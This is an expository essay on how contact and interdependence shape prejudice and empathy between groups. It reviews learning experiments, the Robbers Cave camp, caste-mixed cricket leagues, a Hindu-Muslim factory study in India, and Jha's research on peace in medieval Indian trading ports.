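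Among the Swiss, the bias disappeared in the loss version because they came to think less of fellow Swiss. Their opinion of the outgroup, people from the Middle East, did not improve, and their bias remained in the gain version. The Chinese participants mainly came to rate the German outgroup higher, and rated their own group only slightly lower, so only their result is encouraging for efforts to widen concern. They had started with a lower opinion of outsiders than the Swiss had, which left more room for pleasant surprises.

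The rule also assumes that people learn from insiders and outsiders at the same rate, but they often don't. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which partners shared money and participants learned more readily from bad behaviour by outsiders, so the bias persisted. *Group-dependent learning and decision neural signals underlie the persistence of intergroup bias* also starts from the observation that repeated interactions often fail to remove this bias. In the illustration, if the learning rate for a Balkan man's refusal were 0.5 instead of 0.3, a single refusal would lower his value from 65.7 to 32.9 and cancel nearly all the benefit of two favours.

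### Gaining when someone else is happy

Hein's helper was generous, but when two sides are interdependent, one can benefit from the other's success without anyone intending a kindness. In *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that kind of link can also produce empathy. In four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, participants watched a character go through good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike, and saw their own earnings change after each one. Some gained when the character was happy, while for others the link was reversed.

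Participants who had gained from the character's happiness reported more empathy for it in new scenes, including scenes where they gained nothing. In the last experiment they chose gift cards for the character, and choosing a card it liked sometimes meant losing points. Neuroscience News' *Empathy Can Be Emotionally Conditioned* reports that they were more likely to choose the gift it wanted anyway, or hesitated longer before refusing it. This test comes closer than a brain scan to measuring whether people give weight to another's welfare at their own expense, though the character was a cartoon and belonged to no outgroup. USC Dornsife, the researchers' own college, calls the effect "subtle but meaningful". The comparison group had gained from the character's misfortunes, so part of the effect may be a loss of empathy in that group.

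Rewarding people for dealing with outsiders had less effect. In *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias*, Bischofberger, Saulin and colleagues (2025) had 47 Germans move a figure toward or away from symbols that stood for a German and a Chinese person. Moving toward the Chinese symbol earned five cents 80% of the time and lost five cents otherwise. The odds were reversed for the German symbol. Participants learned to approach the Chinese symbol more, but their average impression of Chinese people barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale.

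The contrast suggests that how people earn the reward matters. Bischofberger's participants earned money by approaching a Chinese person, whatever happened to that person, much as a merchant earns money by dealing with foreigners. Zhang's participants earned money when the other party was happy, more like partners who share a business. If this explains the difference, mutual need will create concern mainly where each side gains from the other's well-being, not just from trading with them. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle this.

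### Watching how others react

People also learn empathy from other onlookers. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) showed women videos of people receiving shocks, along with ratings of how bad another viewer felt while watching. The researchers set these ratings higher than the participant's own earlier ones for some women and lower for others. In the brain-imaging study, with 26 women in each group, participants' ratings moved toward the ones they saw. The shift persisted when they watched new victims without seeing anyone else's ratings.

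Women who had seen strong reactions also said they would spend 26 minutes helping the victim, up from 21 beforehand, while those who had seen weak reactions showed no clear change. The women didn't have to follow through, and the victims weren't members of an outgroup. Still, the result suggests one reason Allport wanted custom to support contact. A white tenant who sees that her neighbours are indifferent to a Black family's troubles may learn to be indifferent too.

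Telling people about empathy seems to work less well than letting them see it. In *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* (2022), researchers told some Americans that empathy is unlimited and others that it is limited, then had them read the testimonies of Syrian refugees who had survived torture. In studies of this kind, people who received the unlimited message reported more empathy, but without a neutral group, researchers could not tell whether that message had raised empathy or the other had lowered it. Tagesson and colleagues added a neutral text and found that such brief messages could lower empathy but not raise it.

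### Three routes from contact to lower prejudice

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence that contact works through empathy comes from a 2008 meta-analysis by Pettigrew and Tropp. They compared three possible mediators, or ways contact might reduce prejudice. People might learn more about the outgroup, become less anxious about meeting its members, or come to empathise with them and see things from their side. Early theorists favoured the first, which lay behind the "Brotherhood Dinners" that American reformers held each February.

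We can estimate how much contact affects prejudice through a mediator by multiplying the link between contact and the mediator by the link between the mediator and prejudice among people with equal contact. The last two columns below show this calculation with Pettigrew and Tropp's figures.

| Route | Samples (people) | Contact to mediator | Mediator to prejudice | Product | Share of the contact–prejudice link |
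|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 17 (2,543) | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 6% |
| Anxiety | 60 (13,343) | −0.29 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 31% |
| Empathy and perspective taking | 14 (2,362) | 0.35 | −0.32 | −0.11 | 30% |

Knowing more about a group seems to do little by itself. Lower anxiety and greater empathy each account for roughly a third of the association between contact and lower prejudice, and the evidence for anxiety is statistically firmer only because many more people took part in those studies. The two shares overlap because people who feel less anxious also tend to feel more empathy. In nine samples that measured both, they together accounted for about half of the association. Pettigrew and Tropp suggest that anxiety may have to subside before empathy can grow, which is plausible because a frightened person has little attention for someone else's troubles.

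Selective publication probably doesn't explain the empathy result, because 10 of its 14 samples were unpublished. However, there were too few studies to separate empathy from perspective taking, which doesn't require concern.

The larger problem is that the evidence is mostly correlational, and correlations among contact, empathy and prejudice cannot show which changes first. In the meta-analysis's model, contact raises empathy, which then lowers prejudice. But contact might lower prejudice first, which then makes it easier for people to sympathize. When the same calculation is run in that order, prejudice "explains" 34% of the link between contact and empathy, about as good a result as the original. A warm temperament could also produce the whole pattern.

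Assigning contact at random would show that contact changes both empathy and prejudice, but not that the change in empathy causes the change in prejudice. A programme might affect the two separately, for example by making people less afraid. To show that contact changes prejudice through empathy, researchers would also have to raise or block empathy independently of contact and see whether prejudice changed.

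Some evidence suggests that people can respond more to another group's pain without having better attitudes toward that group. PsyPost's *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases in empathy* describes people who had lived among another racial group and whose brains responded more to that group's pain than to their own group's. Their implicit attitudes toward the other group were no different from those of the comparison group. The researchers suspect that they had become better at reading pain in unfamiliar faces. If so, daily contact helped them recognize the other group's pain but did not necessarily make them care more about it.

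### Strong empathy for one's own side

Empathy for one's own group can work against outsiders. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, studied Americans' responses to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. They measured parochial empathy, the difference between a person's empathy for the ingroup and for the outgroup. In all three settings, people with more empathy for the outgroup were more willing to help it and less willing to let it come to harm. People with more empathy for the ingroup showed the opposite pattern. Both associations held after the researchers controlled for each person's general empathic concern.

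In the American experiment, Bruneau and colleagues told 84 people that they were on an English-speaking team competing against Arabic speakers. The participants read about good and bad events in the lives of eight people on each side, such as falling seriously ill, and rated how each event made them feel. The average gap between the two sides was small, at 0.23 SD in favour of their own team. But people with a larger gap solved fewer puzzles to earn donations for the Arab Red Crescent. In a survey a week later, they also wanted fewer visas to go to Arabs, and when choosing between civilian victims of drone strikes and victims of the Boston Marathon bombing, they gave less of a bonus to the drone strike victims.

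So the people least likely to help may be compassionate people who sympathise almost entirely with their own side. A programme that makes participants generally more compassionate could fail, or even backfire, if most of the extra compassion goes to their own group. These findings too are correlational, and someone who already dislikes Arabs may both feel less for them and give them less. Sympathy for the ingroup may also do more damage where the groups are in conflict, because helping one side can look like betraying the other.

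*Empathy During Crises* (2025) reports a more favorable result for empathic people. In this German study, those with more empathy felt closer to Ukrainians and Syrians and distinguished less sharply between them and fellow Germans. The two findings are compatible. Generally empathic people may feel closer to everyone, while among equally empathic people, those who reserve their empathy for insiders help outsiders least. It is also easier to feel close to Syrians than to give up a bonus for them.

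Learning about an outsider as an individual can narrow the empathy gap. In *Minding the Gap*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) sorted participants into invented groups and had them read about members of their own group and of a competing one. Brief descriptions of the individuals reduced the bias, and descriptions of what a person was thinking or feeling reduced it most. The descriptions worked by making the person's group harder to notice. This helps the person described, but it may limit how far the sympathy spreads, because a reader who no longer thinks of a frightened woman as an opponent has little reason to feel differently about the other opponents. In Hein's experiment, by contrast, participants could see the helper's Balkan name, and their response to another Balkan man's pain changed as well.

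## Shared goals: a boys' camp in Oklahoma, cricket leagues and a factory in India

In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team set two groups of boys against each other at a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, and then tried to reconcile them. Shared meals and films made no difference. The boys became friendlier only after working on a series of tasks that neither group could complete alone. Psychologists have cited the camp ever since as evidence that hostile groups must need each other before contact helps. The evidence is weaker than the camp's fame suggests. Three later experiments in India allow a stricter test because they randomly assigned people to shared work or play.

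### The Rattlers and the Eagles

Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) describe the experiment in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*. They wanted any hostility to come from the camp itself, so they chose boys who were as alike as possible. All were about eleven years old, white, Protestant and middle class. They lived with both parents, did reasonably well at school, and had never met one another. The parents knew the camp was a research project but, as Bazar notes in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, nobody told them that the staff meant to provoke conflict. The camp had three stages.

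1. For about a week the two groups lived apart, and neither knew for certain until near the end that the other existed. The boys in each group cooked, carried a canoe or pitched tents together, and they named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.
2. The staff then ran a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with pocket knives for the winners. The groups traded insults, raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags.
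3. In the last week the staff tried to make peace, first through contact alone and then through joint tasks.

In the contact phase, the groups met seven times in about a day and a half. They did things in the same places, watching two short films in a hall, letting off firecrackers at a roadside on the Fourth of July, and eating in the mess hall. The staff withdrew each time and left the boys free to mix, but they hardly did. At one supper they threw paper and leftovers at each other, and at lunch the next day they fought with bread rolls and mashed potatoes for about ten minutes.

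That afternoon the staff cut off the camp's drinking water. They closed a valve at the storage tank, put boulders over it, and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. Search parties from both groups followed the pipe, met at the tank, and took turns trying to clear the tap with their knives until an adult finished the job. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first, because the Eagles had no canteens and were thirstier. At supper the boys were throwing food again. They stopped the next morning, after the cook told them she couldn't make such good meals if she had to keep cleaning up.

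Sherif used the term "superordinate goals" for aims, like getting the water back, that both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. More followed over the next few days. The groups pooled their money to hire the film *Treasure Island*, and they swapped tent parts that the staff had deliberately mixed up. When the truck that was to fetch their lunch failed to start, as the staff had planned, the boys tied the tug-of-war rope to its bumper and both groups pulled. On the last evening the groups took turns entertaining each other at a campfire, although no task required it.

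The observers asked the boys which campers they liked and disliked, at the height of the conflict and again at the end. By then there were eleven Rattlers and nine Eagles. The last column below shows the share of choices that would go to the other group if each boy picked at random from the other 19.

| | After the tournament | End of camp | If groups made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% | 47% |
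| Eagles' friendship choices that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 23.2% | 58% |
| Rattlers' dislikes that went to Eagles | 75% | 15% | 47% |
| Eagles' dislikes that went to Rattlers | 95% | 47.1% | 58% |

By the last day the boys no longer singled out the other group for dislike. They still chose friends mostly from their own group, especially the Eagles, who chose Rattlers less than half as often as they would have at random. The joint tasks seem to have removed dislike more completely than they created liking. The share of ratings in which the Eagles gave their own group the highest mark also fell, from about 80% to 54%, though chance could explain that drop.

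### What the adults did

The staff posed as ordinary camp counsellors and were supposed to leave the boys to themselves. But *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014), which draws on interviews with former campers and staff, reports that the adults supplied the matches for burning flags, took photographs during raids, and inflated scores to keep the rivalry going. O. J. Harvey, who organized the 1954 camp, told Perry that the staff let the Eagles win the tournament because some of the boys were already homesick and might have gone home after a defeat. He had also picked athletic boys, hoping they would be more competitive.

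The team had good reason to want a conflict, because its previous camp had failed to produce a usable one. At that camp, in New York State in 1953, the staff let the boys make friends before dividing them into Panthers and Pythons, and the boys resented the separation. When one winning team congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, its counsellor called the boys "soft". Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. A colleague who disapproved told Perry that the experiment was like watching a rat in a maze, and "you don't push the rat". Then a boy found a notebook of observations about the groups, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment, and Sherif ended the camp early.

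The friendships of the first few days may not explain why the boys avoided hostility, because the staff had also split up friends at their first camp, in 1949, and there the conflict developed as planned. It is safer to conclude that rivalry over prizes does not reliably turn children into enemies, even when adults encourage it. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif bases his conclusions on the 1949 and 1954 camps and leaves out the 1953 camp.

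Most of this steering concerned how the conflict began. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem for the claim about shared goals. No second pair of hostile groups stayed at the camp without joint tasks, so nobody knows how much of the hostility would have faded anyway after the tournament. Contact alone lasted a day and a half, just after the flag burnings, while the joint tasks lasted most of a week. The contact also fell short of what Allport recommended. The adults let the insults and food throwing continue, though two cooks threatened to resign over it, so a boy could reasonably infer that the people in charge did not mind.

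Sherif and colleagues concede that, despite their efforts, they could not eliminate the staff's influence. They report that the changes in friendship were statistically significant, but their tests count each choice as separate evidence. Boys who share a cabin influence each other, so the camp is closer to a single case than to a sample of 20. Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* (2018), which discusses Perry's book on the experiments, reasonably argues that the study now looks manipulated but that the theory could still be right.

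On the Fourth of July the boys fought at lunch, worked together at the tank in the late afternoon, and fought again at supper. Such quick changes are hard to explain by hostility fading with time. They suggest that the shared need did produce the cooperation, but that a single task had little effect once it was over.

### Incentives or a wider "us"

Sherif's explanation of why joint tasks reduce hostility begins with what each side stands to gain. In the tournament only one group could win the knives, so every success for the Eagles was a setback for the Rattlers. With the truck, either both groups got lunch or neither did, so a boy who insulted the others delayed his own meal. Friendlier attitudes then develop because hostility no longer serves any purpose and the other group has become useful.

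In their common ingroup identity model, the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio instead emphasize recategorization, which means getting people to see outsiders as insiders. This helps the outsiders because people favour members of their own group. Joint tasks help because people who work together start to think of themselves as one group. They don't have to give up their old identity, so a boy can be a Rattler and a member of the whole camp at once.

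Some of their evidence comes from experiments that changed how people saw the group without changing their incentives. In one, two groups of four discussed a problem in separate rooms and then met around an eight-sided table. People seated alternately, with a member of the other group on either side, felt more like a single group and showed less bias than those seated in two blocks. In another, white fans at a University of Delaware football game were more willing to cooperate with a Black interviewer when the interviewer wore a home-team hat. Neither the seating nor the hat gave people a material reason to be kinder, so recategorization can apparently work without interdependence, although nobody has established how long such effects last.

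The two accounts differ about what should happen once a task is finished. If incentives explain the good behaviour, it should stop when the groups no longer need each other, but if people have come to see themselves as one group, it should last for as long as they keep doing so. A larger group still excludes somebody, as it did the man in the plain shirt in Levine's staged accidents. At Sherif's 1949 camp, the staff had the two groups team up against a visiting softball team. According to Bazar, the peace was temporary and the boys now had a conflict with a third group.

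Robbers Cave offers some support for each account. The renewed food fight after the water crisis fits the incentive account. The journey home fits recategorization better, because the boys asked to travel on one bus, sat without regard to group, and crowded to the front to sing "Oklahoma". But they still thought in terms of two groups. When they paid for *Treasure Island*, each group contributed $3.50, or 39 cents per Eagle and 31 cents per Rattler. The boys accepted this as fair because the two groups had paid the same.

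### Teammates and opponents in Uttar Pradesh

Players in a sports league cooperate with their teammates and compete against other teams, so a league contains both halves of Sherif's experiment. In *Types of Contact* (2021), Lowe reported an experiment with cricket leagues for young men of different castes in the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. He randomly assigned men to a mixed-caste team, a single-caste team, or a control group that did not play in the league. Chance also affected how many opponents from other castes each player faced.

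This design solves several of the problems at Robbers Cave. The leagues ran alongside a control group, so the passage of time cannot explain the results. Men who met as teammates and men who met as opponents played the same game under the same rules. The main difference was whether a man of another caste was helping the player win or trying to beat him.

Having teammates from other castes led to more friendships across caste lines, made players less inclined to favour their own caste, and made them trade more efficiently. Trade is efficient when people make the exchanges that would benefit both sides, so when a man avoids partners of other castes, or cannot easily deal with them, both he and they miss out on gains. According to VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, having opponents from other castes reduced both cross-caste friendships and efficient trade.

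The league as a whole still narrowed the differences between castes, so the benefits of sharing a team outweighed the harm of rivalry. That may not hold for leagues with single-caste teams, where players meet other castes only as opponents. Lowe told the American Economic Association that schools could replace some individual work with small-group projects, giving pupils goals at which they "can succeed and fail together".

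The experiment does not show whether incentives or identity made the difference, because cricket teammates win or lose together and also belong to a named team. Friendships with teammates also do not show that a player feels more warmly toward other castes in general. Christian footballers in Iraq who had Muslim teammates likewise changed how they treated Muslim players more than how they treated Muslim strangers.

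### Work that needs constant coordination

The cricket leagues offer a comparison between players who help each other and players who hinder each other. Ghosh (2025), in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, compared degrees of dependence among people who are all on the same side. He randomly assigned 586 men at a food-processing factory in West Bengal, which employs both Hindus and Muslims, to mixed or all-Hindu teams and kept the teams together for four months.

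Some of the men did what Ghosh calls high-dependency work. At a fast conveyor belt, for example, each worker collects every second or third piece. If one man falls behind, the belt has to slow down for everyone, and nobody can take a break unless his teammates cover for him. Others did low-dependency work, such as preparing dough in the mixing room, where one man weighs the ingredients, another arranges buckets of flour and a third does the mixing. They sometimes coordinate, but one man's slowness does not immediately delay the rest.

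The workers had not chosen their type of job. The firm kept a pool of applicants and filled vacancies in order of arrival, so the men in the two kinds of work should have been broadly similar. This is close to random assignment, though less reliable than Ghosh's lottery for the teams.

Religious mixing lowered output at first, but only in high-dependency work. Over the four months, production lines with mixed teams in high-dependency jobs made 5% less than lines with mixed teams in low-dependency jobs, though the gap shrank from more than 20% at the start to less than 1% by the end. Hindus who had worked alongside Muslims in high-dependency jobs also became less negative on questions such as whether they would take orders from a Muslim or felt comfortable communicating with Muslims. Mixing in low-dependency jobs had little or no effect on Hindus' attitudes.

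Ghosh explains both results by what the Hindus expected. About half of them had been working in all-Hindu teams before the experiment, and 43% had no contact with Muslims outside work. Every Muslim had already worked with Hindus, and only 9% had no contact with Hindus outside work. Ghosh assumes that many Hindus therefore underestimated how hard Muslims would work. There is little point in working fast at a conveyor belt beside a man who you think will fall behind, so the Hindus held back, and output fell.

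On this account, the Muslims put in extra effort until the Hindus noticed that good days were more common than they had expected. Muslims were more likely than Hindus to give up break time for a teammate, especially a Hindu one, even though Hindus initially tended to blame Muslims for poor output. Teams whose Hindu members had worked with Muslims before lost little or no output. The process resembles the learning rule in Hein's experiment, since the Hindus changed their minds when people did better than predicted.

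The extra effort is worthwhile only if a team stays together long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proving himself takes a Muslim worker two units of effort a week for five weeks, and that the smoother work afterwards is worth one unit a week to him. He has put in ten units by the time his teammates change their minds, so he needs another ten weeks to break even. That makes 15 weeks in all, just inside Ghosh's four months. If the firm changed the teams every month, he would never make up for that effort and might not bother. Ghosh suggests that this is why diversity kept lowering output in earlier studies of factories where teams changed often. He also cites work on the American whaling industry, where crews stayed together at sea and the drawbacks of racial diversity diminished over time.

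The burden of the improvement at the factory fell on the minority, who worked harder to correct a mistake that the majority had made. Ghosh's experiment also can't show much about how mixing affected Muslims' attitudes, because it had no all-Muslim teams for comparison. And outside events could undo some of the gains. Mixed teams became less productive in low-dependency jobs as well during the religious tension that followed the riots in New Delhi and the Citizenship Amendment Act, a law that eases citizenship for several groups of migrants but not for Muslims.

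Supervisors seem to understand some of this. Ghosh surveyed more than a hundred at five firms, and they correctly predicted that mixing would reduce output more in high-dependency jobs. Ghosh reports in *Hindu-Muslim relations in an Indian factory* that 90% were still unwilling to separate workers by religion. About a quarter expected the losses to fade, but the supervisors' main worry was that segregation would bring political tensions into the factory.

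### A camp designed to unite

 

The youth camps in West Bengal were meant to bring Hindu and Muslim boys together from the start. In *Creating Cohesive Communities*, Ghosh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 412 boys aged 13 to 18 from low-income families either to a camp or to a control group that stayed at home. The camps lasted 12 days and combined team sports with lectures and discussions on subjects such as democracy, according to VoxDev.

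Sherif's staff let each group make its own flag, but in West Bengal one of the two types of camp gave all the boys the same symbol and uniform. The boys raised the flag, sang the national anthem, chanted support at matches and danced in time with each other. *Collective Rituals and Nation-Building* (Ghosh, 2024), the registered plan for the experiment, cites the idea from classic sociology that such rituals create solidarity. The rituals are also an attempt at recategorization, that is, an attempt to get Hindu and Muslim boys to see each other as campers and as Indians.

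The gains among campers of both religions are better evidence than Robbers Cave that a camp can improve relations, because the control group shows what would have happened without the camp. It is much less clear what caused the gains, since the shared teams, the lectures and the 12 days away from home might each have helped.

Having more teammates of the other religion brought no overall benefit, but mixing the teams may still have contributed to the camps' success. A Hindu boy with only a few Muslim teammates already needed them to win, so adding more Muslims increased his contact with them without introducing dependence. To test whether dependence mattered, the researchers would have needed some boys who attended the camp with boys of the other religion but never shared a team with them.

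### Dependence or mere presence

The cricket leagues show that interdependence alone does not improve relations. Opponents also depend on each other, because each side's result depends on how the other plays, as it did for the Rattlers and the Eagles throughout their tournament. Relations benefit when both sides gain or lose together. When groups need each other but are also rivals, such as two firms that supply each other and compete for the same customers, attitudes could move either way.

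The factory is the best evidence that sharing work does more than sharing a space, since the men in the mixing room were also on the same side and saw each other every day. Political tension affected their output, so they were not simply ignoring each other. But high-dependency work differs from low-dependency work in other ways too. Men at a conveyor belt probably interact more, and each can see how hard the next man is working. If the Hindus changed their minds because they saw Muslims working hard, they might have done so without depending on them, as long as they could see them equally well. An experiment could separate the effect of dependence from that of seeing others work by giving people the same task, in plain sight of each other, and varying only whether they are paid for their joint output or their own.

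Contact can also be useful without a joint task. The white tenants in Wilner's study had no common project with their Black neighbours, but those who talked to them had more favourable attitudes. Sherif's boys, by contrast, met at the height of a feud. A shared task may matter most when people are hostile or would otherwise keep to themselves.

Common goals don't guarantee a good result either, since Clochard found smaller effects in experiments that raters scored higher on common goals. After reviewing the registered experiments, Lowe recommends looking beyond Allport's conditions for what makes contact work. The factory suggests that it may matter how long people expect to stay together and how clearly each can see what the other contributes.

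None of these experiments measured empathic concern. The Hindus' answers about taking orders show respect and ease, which a man can feel toward a colleague without caring about his troubles. The Muslims who gave up their breaks made a sacrifice for outsiders, but Ghosh explains this as an investment in a team that would later run more smoothly. That would be exchange mutualism, which gives no reason to expect the same generosity toward a Hindu who was about to leave the factory.

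A small episode from Robbers Cave comes closer to showing care. The Rattlers had won five dollars in a contest during the contact phase, and when the bus stopped for refreshments on the way home, they spent it on malted milks for all 20 boys. The Rattlers whom observers questioned knew the money would have bought everything their own group wanted, and said they were glad to have shared it. Their leader had proposed this in front of the others, which made it awkward to refuse, and each boy gave up little. But the camp was over, so the Rattlers no longer needed the Eagles for anything.

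## Trade between Hindus and Muslims in India's medieval ports

For almost a thousand years, Muslim merchants shipped goods between India and the Middle East from ports where most people were Hindu. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha, 2013) found that these ports later had far fewer Hindu-Muslim riots than similar towns, even two centuries after the merchants stopped dominating the trade.

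The ports are a good test of the French philosopher Montesquieu's claim, made in 1748, that commerce is "a cure for the most destructive prejudices" and makes people gentle. A rival view is that trade keeps the peace without creating affection, because merchants and their customers have too much to lose from a fight. Montesquieu partly accepted this, complaining in his next chapter that where people are driven by the spirit of commerce, they do even small acts of humanity only for money.

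Both views predict peace while trade is profitable, but they don't easily explain the violence that many trading minorities have suffered, such as the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe. Any account of the Indian ports has to explain why Muslim traders there fared better.

### A network that Hindus could not copy

In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu temple city of Somnath, on the coast of Gujarat, and killed an unknown number of its people. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple let a Muslim trader, Nur-ud-din Firuz of Hormuz, found a mosque on temple land. According to *Maintaining peace across ethnic lines* (Jha, 2007), the temple authorities encouraged Muslims to settle because trade with the Middle East brought in taxes.

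Muslims had an advantage in this trade because of the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. Pilgrims came from across the Islamic world, many to trade as well as pray, and the Hajj became the world's largest textile market. Hindus had almost no access to it. They could not easily build a rival network either, because a network is more useful when it has more members, and theirs would have started with very few. On land, Hindu merchants could divide a long route into short stages and take over each one, but most sea routes can't be split up this way.

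Any Muslim could also join the trade fairly easily. The pilgrimage fixed where and when merchants would meet, so even a recent convert could take part without family connections. When prices in India rose, more Muslims became traders, and the competition gave Hindus better terms. The local population therefore shared in the gains from trade without anyone having to plan it.

Zayn-ud-din al-Malibari, a Muslim cleric, wrote in 1528 that the Hindu rulers of the Malabar coast avoided harming Muslims and respected their customs, although Muslims were less than a tenth of the population. He thought this remarkable and linked it to the prosperity that Muslim trade had brought.

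The Portuguese reached the Indian Ocean by sea in 1498 and blockaded several of the ports. The Dutch and English later competed for the trade, and by the early eighteenth century Muslims no longer dominated it.

### Riots in ports and in other towns

Jha identified 59 towns that had traded directly overseas before the eighteenth century without European involvement. He used newspaper reports and official records to compare their riots between 1850 and 1950 with those in other towns.

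| | Medieval ports | Natural harbours that did not become medieval ports | All towns that were not medieval ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 53 | 476 |
| Hindu-Muslim riots per town | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Towns with at least one riot | 10% | 17% | 42% |

The 59 ports had about eight riots between them in a hundred years. After adjusting for geography and natural disasters, Jha estimates that they had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were roughly 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. On average, the ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, and researchers usually associate both with more violence, so neither wealth nor a small Muslim population explains why they were peaceful.

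Chance could easily produce the small gap in the middle column, where nine of the 53 harbour towns had a riot, compared with six of the 59 ports. The difference in riots per town is much larger, but a few very violent places must account for most of it. The case for the ports therefore depends on the adjusted comparisons, which hold up when the sample includes only towns within 100 kilometres of the coast.

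Muslim merchants might also have chosen towns whose people were already tolerant. To check this, Jha used the shape of the medieval coastline. Storms in the Indian Ocean made sheltered inlets valuable, and 81% of the ports were near one. An inlet is unlikely to make the local people tolerant, so towns that became ports because of their inlets provide a fairer test. The estimates again suggest that the ports had fewer riots, but most are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

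Other comparisons help to show what it was about the ports that mattered:

- Thirteen of the medieval ports had silted up by 1901, so ships could no longer use them. They still had fewer riots than similar towns, which means that continuing sea trade can't explain the difference.
- Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 had no fewer riots than other towns. Being a port was not enough without the medieval trade.
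- Towns on medieval inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy Muslim networks, tended to have more riots.
- Towns with Mughal mints also tended to have more. They were centres of political power, where Hindus and Muslims probably competed for the patronage of the court.

The difference shrank after independence. The partition of India and Pakistan in 1947 drove almost 18 million people from their homes, most of them members of local minorities. Between 1950 and 1995, the medieval ports in India had a little under half as many riots as similar towns, though most of the ports had had at least one riot by 1995.

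### Institutions that outlasted the trade

Jha argues that the trade could still help prevent riots in 1900, though it had lost its importance by the early 1700s, because it left behind institutions. By institutions he means norms, beliefs and organizations that reinforce one another. Hindus and Muslims in the ports had more reason than people elsewhere to prepare for famines and political crises that might threaten their relations, and some of the arrangements they made lasted.

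Certain customs kept the groups from competing, and so preserved peace partly by restricting people's travel and choice of work. Under the norm of *kaala-paani*, or "black water", Hindus who sailed across the ocean lost their caste. In Gujarat the norm became common only when Muslim dominance at sea was declining, so it may have been a response to growing competition. Skilled artisans often took apprentices only from their own group.

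Merchants of both religions also organized boycotts and joint petitions when a powerful person threatened one group. Muslim traders spread the gains from trade by paying for water projects and sometimes for Hindu temples.

The Bohras, a Muslim community descended from Gujarati Hindus who converted in the eleventh century, still have such institutions. Their name comes from a Gujarati verb meaning "to trade". Their religious leader strongly influences what members do for a living, and many sell goods that higher-caste Hindus traditionally avoided, such as hardware. The community also pays for clinics that treat outsiders and helps both Bohras and others after disasters and riots.

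Many Bohras live in Surat, a medieval port less than 140 miles from Ahmedabad. Muslims make up about an eighth of the population in both cities. Ahmedabad was the capital of Gujarat, and Hindu and Muslim weavers there depended on wealthy patrons. Its castes and religious groups lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmedabad had 24 days of rioting, in which more than 324 people died. Surat had much less violence. The two cities differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove anything alone, but across Gujarat, medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have riots during the two months of violence.

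A 2005 survey of nearly 15,000 urban households suggests that the economic differences also persist. In districts whose main town was a medieval port, Muslims were about 18% of the population but almost 40% of small traders, and they were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours. They were also seven percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to say that their neighbourhood had a lot of conflict.

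These institutions kept Hindus and Muslims useful to each other, so the long peace does not show that they had grown fond of each other. New forms of mutual need may have replaced the old one.

### When trade protects a minority

Jha's explanation requires three conditions. The groups must supply things that complement each other, each side must find it hard to seize or copy what the other supplies, and the groups must have some way to share the gains. His model also assumes that the outsiders can leave more easily than the locals. They can therefore threaten to leave if attacked, and their attackers may lose their services for good.

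A simple example with invented numbers shows why each of these matters. Suppose a powerful Hindu landowner earns 10 a year by selling cloth through a Muslim shipper. He could instead rob the shipper of 30, but then the shipper would leave and nobody would replace him. The landowner counts next year's income at 80% of this year's, the year after at 80% of that, and so on. The value to him of continuing to trade is therefore

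10 + 8 + 6.4 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

Since 50 is more than 30, he leaves the shipper alone. The table changes one part of the story at a time.

| Situation | Value of peace | Value of robbery |
|---|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 50 | 30 |
| The Muslim sells the same cloth and costs the landowner 4 a year | −20 | 30 |
| The landowner can copy or seize the business and earn 8 a year from it, starting next year | 50 | 62 |
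| A single shipping family keeps most of the gains, so the landowner earns only 4 a year and could steal 60 | 20 | 60 |
| The shipper can't leave or withhold his services, so the landowner still earns 10 a year from next year | 50 | 70 |
| All the conditions hold, but in a famine the landowner counts next year's income at only 50% | 20 | 30 |

**Complementary services.** When the two men compete, the landowner gains from driving the other away even if there is nothing to steal. A rival who can easily leave is then a better target than a local one, who will probably stay because he has nowhere else to go. The ability to leave therefore protects outsiders only when they provide a useful service instead of competing with locals.

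**Services that are hard to seize or copy.** White farmers in Zimbabwe produced food that others needed, but their advantage lay in land, which can be seized. Skills are harder to take, but other people can learn them. Spain's rulers had long relied on educated Jews as administrators. By the time they expelled the Jews in 1492, many Jews had converted to Christianity and could do the same work. The men in Ghosh's factory needed one another every day, but the firm could replace any of them from its pool of applicants.

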